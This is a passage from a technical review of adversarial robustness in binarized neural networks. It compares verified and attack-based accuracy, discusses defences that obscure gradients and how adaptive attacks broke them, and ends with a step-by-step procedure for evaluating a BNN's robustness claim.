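With the clipped estimator, about half of the images that withstood PGD still had an adversarial example. This is probably because a network can lower its loss in adversarial training either by becoming robust or by pushing its weighted sums out of the range where the estimator passes a gradient, which makes PGD fail. Choosing $\alpha$ again at every epoch makes it harder to hide the gradient this way, since the attacker's gradient adjusts as the sums move.

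The gap alone would be ambiguous evidence. Each row uses its own gradient rule for both training and attack, so a smaller gap could mean only that the attack had improved. But verified accuracy doesn't depend on any gradient, and it rose from 11.13% to 20.08% while accuracy on unaltered images stayed almost the same. PGD accuracy improved by less than two points, which an experimenter with only those figures could easily have dismissed. Each setting was trained only once, so small differences between rows may not be reliable, but the near doubling of verified accuracy probably is.

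### Verified comparison with full-precision networks

Jia and Rinard took the results for full-precision networks with the same layers from Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019), who had also trained their networks to be easy to verify. The last column shows the share of images for which the full-precision verifier did not finish within 120 seconds.

| Test | BNN, verified | Full-precision, verified | Full-precision, undecided |
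|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1, small | 89.29% | 94.33% | 0.05% |
| MNIST 0.1, larger | 91.68% | 95.6% | 0% |
| MNIST 0.3, small | 66.42% | 80.68% | 1.02% |
| MNIST 0.3, larger | 77.59% | 59.6% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-10 2/255, small | 26.13% | 45.93% | 1.86% |
| CIFAR-10 2/255, larger | 30.49% | 41.4% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10 8/255, small | 18.93% | 20.27% | 2.47% |
| CIFAR-10 8/255, larger | 22.55% | 19.8% | 5.4% |

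Jia and Rinard call the verified accuracy of binarized and full-precision networks "comparable" in most cases, which is generous. The full-precision network leads in six of the eight tests, by between 1 and 20 points. The BNN leads in the other two, but the undecided images could reverse both results. On MNIST at 0.3, the larger full-precision network's true robust accuracy is between 59.6% and 83.7%, a range that includes the BNN's 77.59%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the range is 19.8% to 25.2%, which also includes the BNN's figure. Xiao and colleagues also tested their larger networks on only the first 1,000 images.

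The BNNs do relatively better if we divide verified accuracy by accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255, both small networks keep about half of their clean accuracy. The larger BNN keeps 64%, while the larger full-precision network keeps at most 59%, even if we count all its undecided images as robust. This is some evidence that binarization, or the penalty on large required numbers, makes a network's correct answers more stable at that budget. But the ratio makes a network that gets only easy images right look more robust than it is, and at 2/255 the small full-precision network keeps 75% of its clean accuracy, compared with 56% for the small BNN.

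The BNNs' proofs were 338 to 2,441 times faster, including the time to build the formula. At the reported averages, checking 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 would take under five minutes for the small BNN and more than seven days for the small full-precision network. Xiao and colleagues' times come from their own paper, so different hardware may account for a little of the speed difference.

The proofs for BNNs are also more trustworthy in one respect. Verifiers for full-precision networks use exact real arithmetic, but the networks themselves run in floating point, which introduces rounding errors. In separate work, Jia and Rinard exploited this difference to construct adversarial examples for networks that an exact verifier had declared robust. This attack doesn't apply to BNNs because counting whole numbers involves no rounding.

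### Does binarization improve adversarial training?

Researchers can only verify networks that are much smaller and less accurate than the ones people would want to use, so larger networks can only be tested with attacks. Gupta and Ajanthan trained four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using adversarial examples from seven steps of PGD. One was full-precision, and the other three had weights binarized with BinaryConnect or one of two later methods, GD-tanh and MD-tanh-S. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The last column uses the better of the two logit scalings for each network.

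| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | PGD | Brendel-Bethge | Scaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision | 48.73% | 48.43% | 47.17% |
| BinaryConnect | 41.29% | 40.14% | 39.34% |
| GD-tanh | 42.77% | 42.94% | 42.14% |
| MD-tanh-S | 41.34% | 40.69% | 40.67% |

Full precision leads by 5 to 8 points. The measured accuracies are upper bounds on robustness, but very different attacks agree to within about two points on each network, and the attacker has an exact gradient for all four. A better attack therefore seems unlikely to close the gap. By contrast, when a weight-binarized ResNet-18 was trained without adversarial examples, scaling its logits reduced its accuracy under attack from 27% to zero. Adversarial training seems to have removed most of the gradient masking along with much of the vulnerability.

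The comparison doesn't include fully binarized networks, but Galloway and colleagues did train some with PGD on MNIST, using the scaled version of their BNN. For both kinds of network, they used 40-step PGD at a budget of 0.3 during the last five epochs, then tested with FGSM at the same budget.

| Filters in the first layer | Full-precision | Scaled BNN |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 80.2% | 67% |
| 128 | 82.9% | 74.3% |
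| 256 | 85% | 85.6% |

The BNN catches up only at the largest width, where the difference is within the variation between training runs. A one-step attack is also a weak test of a BNN. Even 100 steps of PGD overstated robustness by 10 to 14 points on the two MNIST networks that Jia and Rinard trained at this budget. The widest BNN's true robustness may therefore be well below 85.6%.

Weaker adversarial training helped the BNNs less. When Galloway and colleagues trained with FGSM examples instead, the widest full-precision network kept 70% accuracy at 0.3, the plain BNN 58% and the scaled BNN 41%. The plain BNN had scored higher without adversarial training, at 78%, but largely because of gradient masking.

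Galloway and colleagues trace the difficulty to how BNNs learn. A binary weight changes sign only when the stored real number behind it crosses zero. As training goes on, these numbers move away from zero and fewer signs flip. The network can therefore barely respond to adversarial examples introduced late in training, but if they are introduced too early, it may fail to learn the ordinary images.

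### Binary activations can amplify a small change

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, argue that quantized activations can amplify small changes as they pass through a network. This can happen in a BNN because the sign function greatly enlarges a few small changes, though it removes most of them. If a unit's weighted sum falls from 0.01 to −0.01, its output changes by 2, a hundred times the change in the sum, but if the sum falls from 3 to 2, the output doesn't change at all.

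The effect of an attack depends on how many units have sums close to their thresholds. Suppose an attack flips 5 of the 100 units in a layer. Each unit in the next layer adds up those 100 outputs with weights of −1 and +1, so its sum is typically about 10 in size. If the five flips all push the same way, they move that sum by 10, which is enough to flip many units in the next layer. If no unit flips, the later layers receive the same inputs as before.

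This weakens the argument that coarse activations make a network robust by filtering out small changes. An attacker can aim those changes at the units nearest their thresholds. Gupta and Ajanthan cite Lin, Gan and Han as evidence that networks with quantized activations are vulnerable, and point out that Lin, Gan and Han's proposed defence assumes full-precision weights. The defence therefore doesn't carry over directly to fully binarized networks.

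The verified results are more consistent with binary activations amplifying small input changes than with filtering them out. Without adversarial training, the small CIFAR-10 network could be fooled by a change of 2/255 on every sampled image it had classified correctly. But a full-precision network might have done no better, so this doesn't show that the binary activations caused the weakness.

### The case for a benefit

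The best argument for BNNs is the robustness they offer for a given amount of memory and computation. Galloway and colleagues concluded from their PGD-trained networks that a BNN with enough capacity can match full precision with far fewer resources. In their experiments, the BNN with 256 filters kept 85.6% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 80.2% for the full-precision network with 64. Quadrupling the number of filters multiplies the weights between hidden convolutional layers by 16, but each binary weight takes up a thirty-second of the memory, so the BNN's hidden layers need roughly half as much memory. On a device with little memory, that may be the comparison that matters. However, the accuracy figures come from a one-step attack, and nobody has repeated the comparison with proofs.

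Jia and Rinard make a different argument, that a BNN's owner can find out how robust it is. A slightly less robust network with a complete proof may be more useful than a more robust one whose verifier runs out of time on a quarter of the images. Fast proofs also let researchers check more complicated designs. For MNIST, Jia and Rinard combined the small and the larger BNN and rejected any image on which they disagreed, so an attacker has to make both networks give the same wrong answer. At a budget of 0.3, the solver proved that attacks could succeed on 17.21% of images, compared with 33.58% for the small network and 22.41% for the larger one. Accuracy on unaltered digits was 93.32%, three points lower than for the larger network alone.

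### Verification in 2025 and 2026

If a solver returns an adversarial image, anyone can check it by running it through the network. A claim that no such image exists is harder to check, and a bug in the solver could produce a false one. MiniSatCS doesn't output proofs of such claims, so the verified accuracies above depend on its code being correct.

Yang and colleagues built a solver that records each step of its reasoning, and a separate program that checks the record. They proved mathematically that the checker works correctly. While they were developing the solver, the checking process exposed an error that ordinary testing would have had trouble finding. When the solver rewrote the constraint of a unit with output 0, it reversed the statements but did not update the lists that kept track of them, so it drew false conclusions.

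They tested their system on 960 robustness questions about BNNs of various sizes, with a limit on how many input bits may change. Only 125 had no adversarial input within that limit. Their system produced a checked proof for 124 of these within the 500-second time limit. A standard solver and checker that translate the network into ordinary clauses did so for 77. Without proof checking, the new solver was about twice as fast as MiniSatCS.

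For the other 835 cases, Yang and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no answer isn't informative enough, because a network that fails on one permitted input in a trillion gets the same answer as one that fails on half. Their system therefore estimates the number of adversarial inputs. It adds random constraints, each of which removes about half of the remaining adversarial inputs, until few enough are left to list. If 12 are left after ten constraints, the estimate is $12\times 2^{10}$, or 12,288. With their settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number at least 80% of the time. The system finished and checked 827 of the 960 counts, compared with 41 for the earlier method.

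Other recent work looks for hardware that might speed up the search. An Ising machine is a device that settles into a state of low energy, where each pair of its two-valued elements adds to or subtracts from the total. Singh, Saeedi and Zhang (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, turn a BNN into such an energy function. Every step of the network's calculation becomes an equation, and any violation adds a squared penalty. For a unit with three inputs $q_1$, $q_2$, $q_3$ and output $y$, the equation is

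$$2y+a=q_1+q_2+q_3 ,$$

where $a$ is an extra bit. The output $y$ is then 1 exactly when at least two inputs are 1. A state with no penalties describes a valid run of the network on an altered image that it misclassifies.

The networks are tiny. The largest takes full-size MNIST images but has only seven hidden units and is 66% accurate on ten digits. It still produces more than a million constraints. A solver running on ordinary computers satisfied all of them and found an adversarial image when allowed to flip up to 128 pixels between black and white. For the hardware test, Singh and colleagues used a two-class network with three hidden layers and three hidden units. Fujitsu's digital annealer satisfied all 1,273 constraints in about 0.4 seconds, while D-Wave's quantum annealer satisfied at most 356.

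In *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose doing the search on a memory chip and accepting imperfect solutions. A solution that violates some constraints may still contain an altered image that fools the network, and running the network once on that image shows whether it does. On their largest two-class network, 438 of 2,000 solutions for one class and 1,510 for the other gave successful attacks. The reported 178-fold speed-up over an ordinary processor is a projection from an earlier chip. The networks are also inaccurate, scoring 16%, 70% and 56% on a two-class task.

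Both papers demonstrate attacks, despite their titles. An Ising machine searches by trial and error, so, like PGD, it can't prove that a network is robust on an image.

Exact proofs will probably remain hard in general. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) shows that a BNN can imitate any logical formula. For instance, a unit that computes $\operatorname{sign}(x_1+x_2+x_3+2)$ from inputs of −1 and +1 outputs −1 only if all three inputs are −1, so it works as an "or". Deciding whether any input makes the network output +1 is therefore as hard as deciding whether a formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem with no known algorithm that is fast in every case. The same holds if an attacker can change every pixel in a rectangle independently. Jia and Rinard's proofs take milliseconds because they trained their networks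 to avoid the hard cases.

An attack that covers a rectangle of the image with a single shade $c$ is easy to check for, because the sign function is flat on either side of zero. Each weighted sum in the first layer is a linear function of $c$, so each first-layer unit switches at most once as $c$ varies. The later layers can change only when a first-layer unit does. If the first layer has 500 units, testing at most 501 shades for each position of the rectangle therefore covers every possible shade. Goyal and Dutta use this to prove that checking robustness against such patches takes only polynomial time.

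None of these methods has been shown to work on a BNN as accurate as the fully binarized ResNet-18 that Gupta and Ajanthan attacked, which classified 87.67% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A proof would add little for that network, since their attack had already lowered the upper bound on its robust accuracy to 0.03%. Proofs would be more informative for a large, fully binarized network with adversarial training, because neither the attacks nor the verifiers described here have determined how robust such a network is.

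## What binarized networks show about defences that obscure gradients

Engineers binarized networks to save memory, and the poor gradients were a side effect. Other researchers have built discrete or discontinuous parts into networks as a defence, sometimes explicitly to make the gradient useless. Most of these defences lost their apparent robustness once someone adapted the attack to them.

### Nine defences from 2018

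Athalye and colleagues re-attacked the defences in all papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker, except two that came with proofs. That left nine defences, which were therefore not selected for being weak. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

| Defence | How it works | Accuracy left |
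|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel into a row of bits | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image first | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position on each run | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Sets random activations to zero | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs at unusual distances from their neighbours | 5% |
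| PixelDefend | Replaces the image with a more probable one close by | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the nearest one a generator can produce | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on examples made for another network | 15% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences because the datasets and budgets differ. Most of the figures are for a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but the cascade figure is for 0.015, and Defense-GAN was too inaccurate on anything harder than MNIST.

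Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN. They showed that its generator can produce adversarial examples, which a perfect version of the defence would pass on unchanged. The actual defence uses gradient descent to search for the nearest image the generator can produce, and it often misses these examples, so some of the 55% accuracy comes from errors in that search.

The last two defences in the table don't obscure their gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of either below what its designers had claimed. Of the nine defences, only plain adversarial training kept a large share of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

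Thermometer encoding is the closest of the nine to a BNN. With $l$ levels, bit $k$ of a pixel $x$ is 1 if $x>k/l$. Its designers knew that ordinary gradient descent can't run on bits, so they built their own attack, which searches over the possible encodings. The 50% accuracy they reported comes from this attack. Athalye and colleagues kept the true encoding in the forward pass and differentiated a different function in the backward pass:

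$$\hat\tau(x)_k=\min\big(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1\big).$$

The substitute's slope is 1 for every bit that is on and 0 for the rest. For a pixel of 0.66 and ten levels, the gradient comes from the first six bits. The seventh bit, which would be the next to change if the pixel got brighter, contributes nothing. Even with this rough substitute, the attack cut accuracy to 1% at a perturbation budget of 0.015.

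The designers also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding, so the encoding had made the network easier to fool. The designers' own results already contained a warning, because adversarial examples computed on an adversarially trained network without the encoding left 67% accuracy, 13 points less than their direct attack did.

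### k-Winners-Take-All

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) proposes an activation function, k-WTA, designed to destroy the gradient. It keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. If a layer computes (3.0, 1.1, 1.0, 0.2) and $k$ is 2, it passes on (3.0, 1.1, 0, 0). Raising the third value to 1.2 changes the output to (3.0, 0, 1.2, 0). A unit in the next layer with weights of 0.5 and −0.5 on the second and third values then receives −0.6 from them instead of 0.55.

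Unlike a sign unit, a k-WTA unit passes on real numbers, so its exact gradient isn't zero. But that gradient is correct only until the set of winners changes, and in a wide layer a tiny change to the image is enough to change the set. Xiao and colleagues knew of no smooth function that could replace k-WTA in the backward pass. They argued that even if one existed, its errors would build up from layer to layer and make the attack fail. The same argument would apply to a deep BNN, but gradient attacks succeeded there.

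The networks still trained easily. Xiao and colleagues explain that the jumps are dense when the image varies but sparse when the weights vary, and that the training loss averages over many images. A network can therefore train easily even when its gradients with respect to the image are nearly useless to an attacker. This makes trainability a poor reason for Gupta and Ajanthan to have ruled out shattered gradients in BNNs.

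On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 0.031, the k-WTA network with a tenth of its units active kept 13.1% accuracy under the strongest of several attacks, while the ordinary ReLU network fell to 0%. With adversarial training, the k-WTA network kept 50.7% and the ReLU network 43.6%.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked both k-WTA networks again. They first ran PGD for 400 steps, but the loss swung up and down without rising reliably, and adversarial examples seemed to turn up by chance. When they plotted the network's output along a random direction, it stayed roughly constant and then jumped, even for changes of less than a tenth of a percent.

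At each of its 100 steps, the attack therefore computed the gradient at 20,000 random points around the current image and followed the mean. Averaging largely cancelled out the jumps and left the overall trend. Accuracy fell to 0% on the plain k-WTA network and 0.16% on the adversarially trained one. An adversarially trained network without k-WTA keeps over 40% at this budget, so adding k-WTA removed almost all the robustness that adversarial training provides.

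This attack would fail on a fully binarized network, whose exact gradient is zero at practically every point and so has a mean of zero. But the attacker can average outputs instead. For a score $f$ and Gaussian noise $\delta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E\big[f(x+\delta)\big]=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[\delta\,f(x+\delta)\big],$$

and the right-hand side contains no derivative. Take the earlier neuron with weights (1, −1, 1, 1) and a sum of 0.1. Noise of 0.05 on each pixel gives the sum a standard deviation of 0.1, so the average output is about 0.68 and its gradient is about 4.8 times the weights. The attacker gets the right direction without choosing a substitute for the sign function, at the price of many runs of the network. SPSA, which did far better than FGSM against the fully binarized network of Bernhard and colleagues, works on a similar principle.

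### EMPIR, an ensemble of mixed precision

*EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) built a defence on the claim that low-precision networks resist attack, citing Galloway and colleagues as evidence. Because low-precision networks lose accuracy on ordinary images, it combined two of them with a full-precision network by vote. For CIFAR-10, both low-precision networks had 2-bit activations, with 4-bit weights in one and 2-bit weights in the other. They add little memory, because their weights together take 6 bits for every 32 in the full-precision network.

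Sen and colleagues attacked the ensemble on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1 for every attack except Carlini-Wagner, which has none.

| Attack | Full-precision network | EMPIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.54% | 72.56% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 13.38% | 48.51% |
| FGSM | 10.28% | 20.45% |
| BIM | 11.97% | 24.59% |
| PGD | 10.69% | 13.55% |
| Average of the four attacks | 11.58% | 26.78% |

The main reported result is an average across attacks, but an attacker would use whichever attack works best. Judged by PGD, the ensemble's accuracy is at most 13.55%, only about three points above the undefended network's. Most of the apparent gain comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which can change the image by any amount and so should eventually fool any network. BIM and PGD differ only in their starting point, yet their results differ by 11 points on the ensemble and by little more than one on the ordinary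 network.

Even the ordinary network's figures look too high. It kept 10% accuracy at a budget of 0.1, while Xiao and colleagues' undefended network had 0% under PGD at less than a third of that budget. The networks are different, but the gap suggests that the attack was weak even against a network with no defence.

Tramèr and colleagues didn't need to supply a substitute gradient for the quantized layers because the EMPIR code already contained one. Sen and colleagues had averaged the gradients of only the networks that voted for the winning class. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the class probabilities of all three networks and ran PGD on the result, using 100 steps rather than 40. This reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. They considered their loss poorly matched to the defence, since an attacker has to fool only two of the three networks, but they saw no need to improve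 it.

### Networks trained with 0-1 loss

A group at the New Jersey Institute of Technology has studied networks that have sign activations but were never trained with a gradient. Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks*, minimize the 0-1 loss, which is simply the share of training images that the network gets wrong:

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1-\operatorname{sign}\big(y_i f(x_i)\big)\Big),\qquad y_i\in\{-1,+1\}.$$

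This loss is as flat as the sign function, so training proceeds by trial and error. It picks 128 weights of one unit at random, changes each in turn by a fixed amount, and keeps the single change that lowers the loss most, provided the loss on the full training set also falls. The weights are real numbers, so these networks are not BNNs. Each has one hidden layer of 20 units, and 100 networks with different random starts vote on the class.

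Xue and colleagues tested 0-1-loss networks on two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. In a transfer attack, they trained an ordinary network on the target's predictions, made adversarial examples for that network, and tried them on the target. At a perturbation budget of 0.125, the 0-1-loss networks kept 40% accuracy, while BNNs and ordinary networks of the same size fell almost to zero. This is below the 50% expected from guessing, but still far above the other networks' accuracy. The result is also evidence that sign activations don't protect a network, since the BNNs had them too.

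They also measured how much two attacks changed an image to alter the prediction, but on only five images. For one image, the Boundary Attack changed pixels by up to 0.58, whereas HopSkipJump, a more efficient attack of the same kind, changed them by up to 0.16. The first attack had therefore stopped far from the nearest adversarial example, and the second may have too. For the BNN, the figures were 0.17 and 0.04. Each attack ran for 100 iterations because a single image could take days.

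*Accuracy of white box and black box adversarial attacks* (2023), from the same group, adds a white-box test on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Under PGD, the 0-1-loss networks kept 31% accuracy, while three other kinds of network kept almost none. One of the three used sign activations and the straight-through estimator, and another used ReLU activations and the same trial-and-error training as the 0-1-loss networks. The paper therefore concludes that the protection probably comes from the 0-1 loss.

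The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the first of these networks also differs from the 0-1-loss network in its training method, and the second in its activations. Nobody trained sign activations by trial and error with an ordinary loss, so the combination of sign activations and gradient-free training could explain the difference. Training through the straight-through estimator favours weights for which that estimator gives useful gradients, whereas trial and error does not. PGD could therefore do worse against a network trained by trial and error even if its decision boundary were just as close.

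The 0-1 loss can't protect a finished network directly, since attackers can choose their own loss and use the real-valued score that each network computes before its final decision. No independent adaptive attack on these networks seems to have been published, so 31% is the designers' own upper bound. An exact test of a single ensemble member would take fairly little computation, because an integer program for 20 hidden units needs only 20 bits, compared with 2,000 for the full vote.

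Poor transfer between models doesn't settle whether robustness is real either. *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models* (2020) reports that attacks computed on one 0-1-loss model are ineffective even against other 0-1-loss models, because each training run finds a different solution. But an attacker who has a network's weights can attack it directly, without a substitute model.

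### What hidden gradients prove

The gradient helps an attacker find the decision boundary. A defence that only removes the gradient doesn't move the boundary, so every adversarial example still exists.

A network with hidden gradients can still be robust. The larger MNIST network of Jia and Rinard is fully binarized, yet their solver proved it robust on more than three quarters of the test images at a budget of 0.3. That network was adversarially trained, and confirming its robustness required a proof. When gradients are masked, a failed gradient attack is very weak evidence of robustness. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) makes this point about images on which the loss is close to zero, where an attack often fails because it has no direction to follow, so the failure is no sign of robustness.

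The re-evaluations justify starting out sceptical. All seven of the 2018 defences that hid their gradients lost most or all of their claimed robustness, or kept it only through imperfections. Tramèr and colleagues later weakened all 13 defences they examined, not all of which hid their gradients, and found that most gave no improvement. By then, designers tested nearly every new defence with an adaptive attack of their own, up from about a third in 2018. So a paper's report of its own adaptive attack is weak evidence that its defence is robust. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, and say that some of these ideas may still help in another form.

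The usual warning signs of obscured gradients can also be absent. One sign is that black-box attacks beat white-box ones, and Xiao and colleagues looked for this but didn't find it. Their plain k-WTA network kept 13.3% accuracy under PGD, a white-box attack, and 62.6% under a transfer attack, as one would expect if the gradients were reliable. Its true accuracy under attack was 0%. The test didn't reveal this because it only compares the two attacks with each other, and both were weak.

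Gradient masking can be present even when a defence's accuracy falls as the attack budget grows. One ensemble, in which each network predicts one bit of a code word for the class, showed such a decline, and its designers took this as evidence against masking. But the ensemble still had almost 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. With pixels between 0 and 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The ensemble must then give every image the same answer, so its accuracy under the strongest attack can't exceed 10% on ten equally common classes. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a numerically unstable chain of logarithms and exponentials after the last layer. They removed these operations, changed the loss, and reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to less than 5%.

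The problem persists in recent image classifiers. In 2025, Lun, Feng and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained spiking network. PGD failed on 72% of images when it used the surrogate gradient from training, but on only 38% when it used a better one.

### Is a costlier attack worth something?

Hidden gradients can still offer some protection by making attacks require more computation. The attack on k-WTA computes 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps, or two million for one image, while PGD often needs a few dozen. An attacker who has to fool a system within seconds, or who pays for each query, may give up.

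A defence is only as hard to break as the easiest attack that works, and hiding a network's gradients hinders only the attacks that need them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) tested this on defensive distillation, which hides the gradient by enlarging the logits. FGSM failed when applied directly to the distilled network, but it succeeded at every distillation temperature when the attacker trained an undistilled substitute on the network's answers and attacked that instead. According to *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), distillation also has little effect on the number of queries that HopSkipJump needs, since this attack uses only the predicted class.

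Transfer attacks aren't always an easy way around obscured gradients. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best ones usually succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom refute a claim of less than about 50% accuracy under attack. They work well only if the substitute closely resembles the target, and training a second network with the same architecture doesn't guarantee that. The designers of k-WTA used an off-the-shelf network as their main substitute. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that they never considered an attacker with the full training data and the ability to query the target. Examples made on an ordinary network often fail against BNNs too, while a substitute trained on the BNN's own outputs did much better. Hidden gradients may therefore stop an attacker who has neither the weights nor any way to query the network, but an attacker who can buy a device containing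 the BNN has both.

Obscured gradients also make adversarial training harder for the defender. Adversarial training attacks every batch of images, so it needs an attack that takes only a few steps. An attacker can compute two million gradients for a single image, but a defender can't do that for 50,000 training images over many epochs. If the short attack fails because of the gradient, the network trains on examples that aren't adversarial and learns little from them. This explains why thermometer encoding and k-WTA made adversarial training worse. It also fits Jia and Rinard's finding that their larger CIFAR-10 network nearly doubled its verified accuracy once they replaced the clipped estimator with a better gradient rule.

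### Evaluating a binarized network

These results suggest a procedure for testing a claim that a BNN is robust.

1. **State the claim.** The evaluator names the dataset, the distance, the budget and what the attacker knows, which should include the weights. A full-precision network with the same layers and the same training serves as the baseline. Both networks should be available for others to attack.

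2. **Measure the gradient before attacking.** Useful figures are the share of pixels whose gradient is exactly zero, the share of images with almost no loss, and the share of weighted sums outside the estimator's clip. These show whether the sign functions, the size of the logits or both are likely to cause trouble. If the network draws weights at random, the evaluator also checks how much the gradient varies between runs.

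3. **Repair each fault separately.** For the sign functions, the evaluator tries several substitute gradients of different widths and keeps the true functions in the forward pass. For the logits, the evaluator rescales them or uses a loss that ignores their scale. For random weights, the attack averages over many draws or uses the stored real-valued weights. The baseline gets the same attacks, since some of these repairs strengthen attacks on full-precision networks too.

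4. **Run the attack until it stops improving.** One of the 13 defences, which trains an ensemble to be diverse, had no obvious way of hiding its gradients, and its designers reported 48% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size and got 26%. With 250 steps instead of 10 they got 10%, and with three attempts per image 7%. The Brendel-Bethge attack, repeated a few times on the images that were left, brought accuracy to 0%.

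5. **Add attacks that search differently.** BIM and PGD are too similar to check each other. Better choices are the Brendel-Bethge attack, a random search that can move across flat regions, a gradient estimate from averaged outputs, and a substitute trained on the BNN's own answers. The evaluator counts an image as lost if any attack succeeds on it, and never averages accuracy over attacks.

6. **Test the attack where the answer is known.** At a budget of 0.5, accuracy must fall to the level of guessing or below. On a small BNN of the same design, an exact solver can find every image that has an adversarial example, and the evaluator can count how many of them the attack misses. If it misses many, its result on the large network deserves little trust.

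7. **Prove what can be proved.** For a network that a solver can handle, the evaluator reports verified accuracy next to adversarial accuracy. For a larger one, the report should say plainly that the figure is only an upper bound.

8. **Attack once more after the design is final.** Athalye and colleagues compare this last adaptive attack to a final measurement on test data. If the designers change the network in response to a successful attack, the new version needs a new attack, designed with knowledge of the change.
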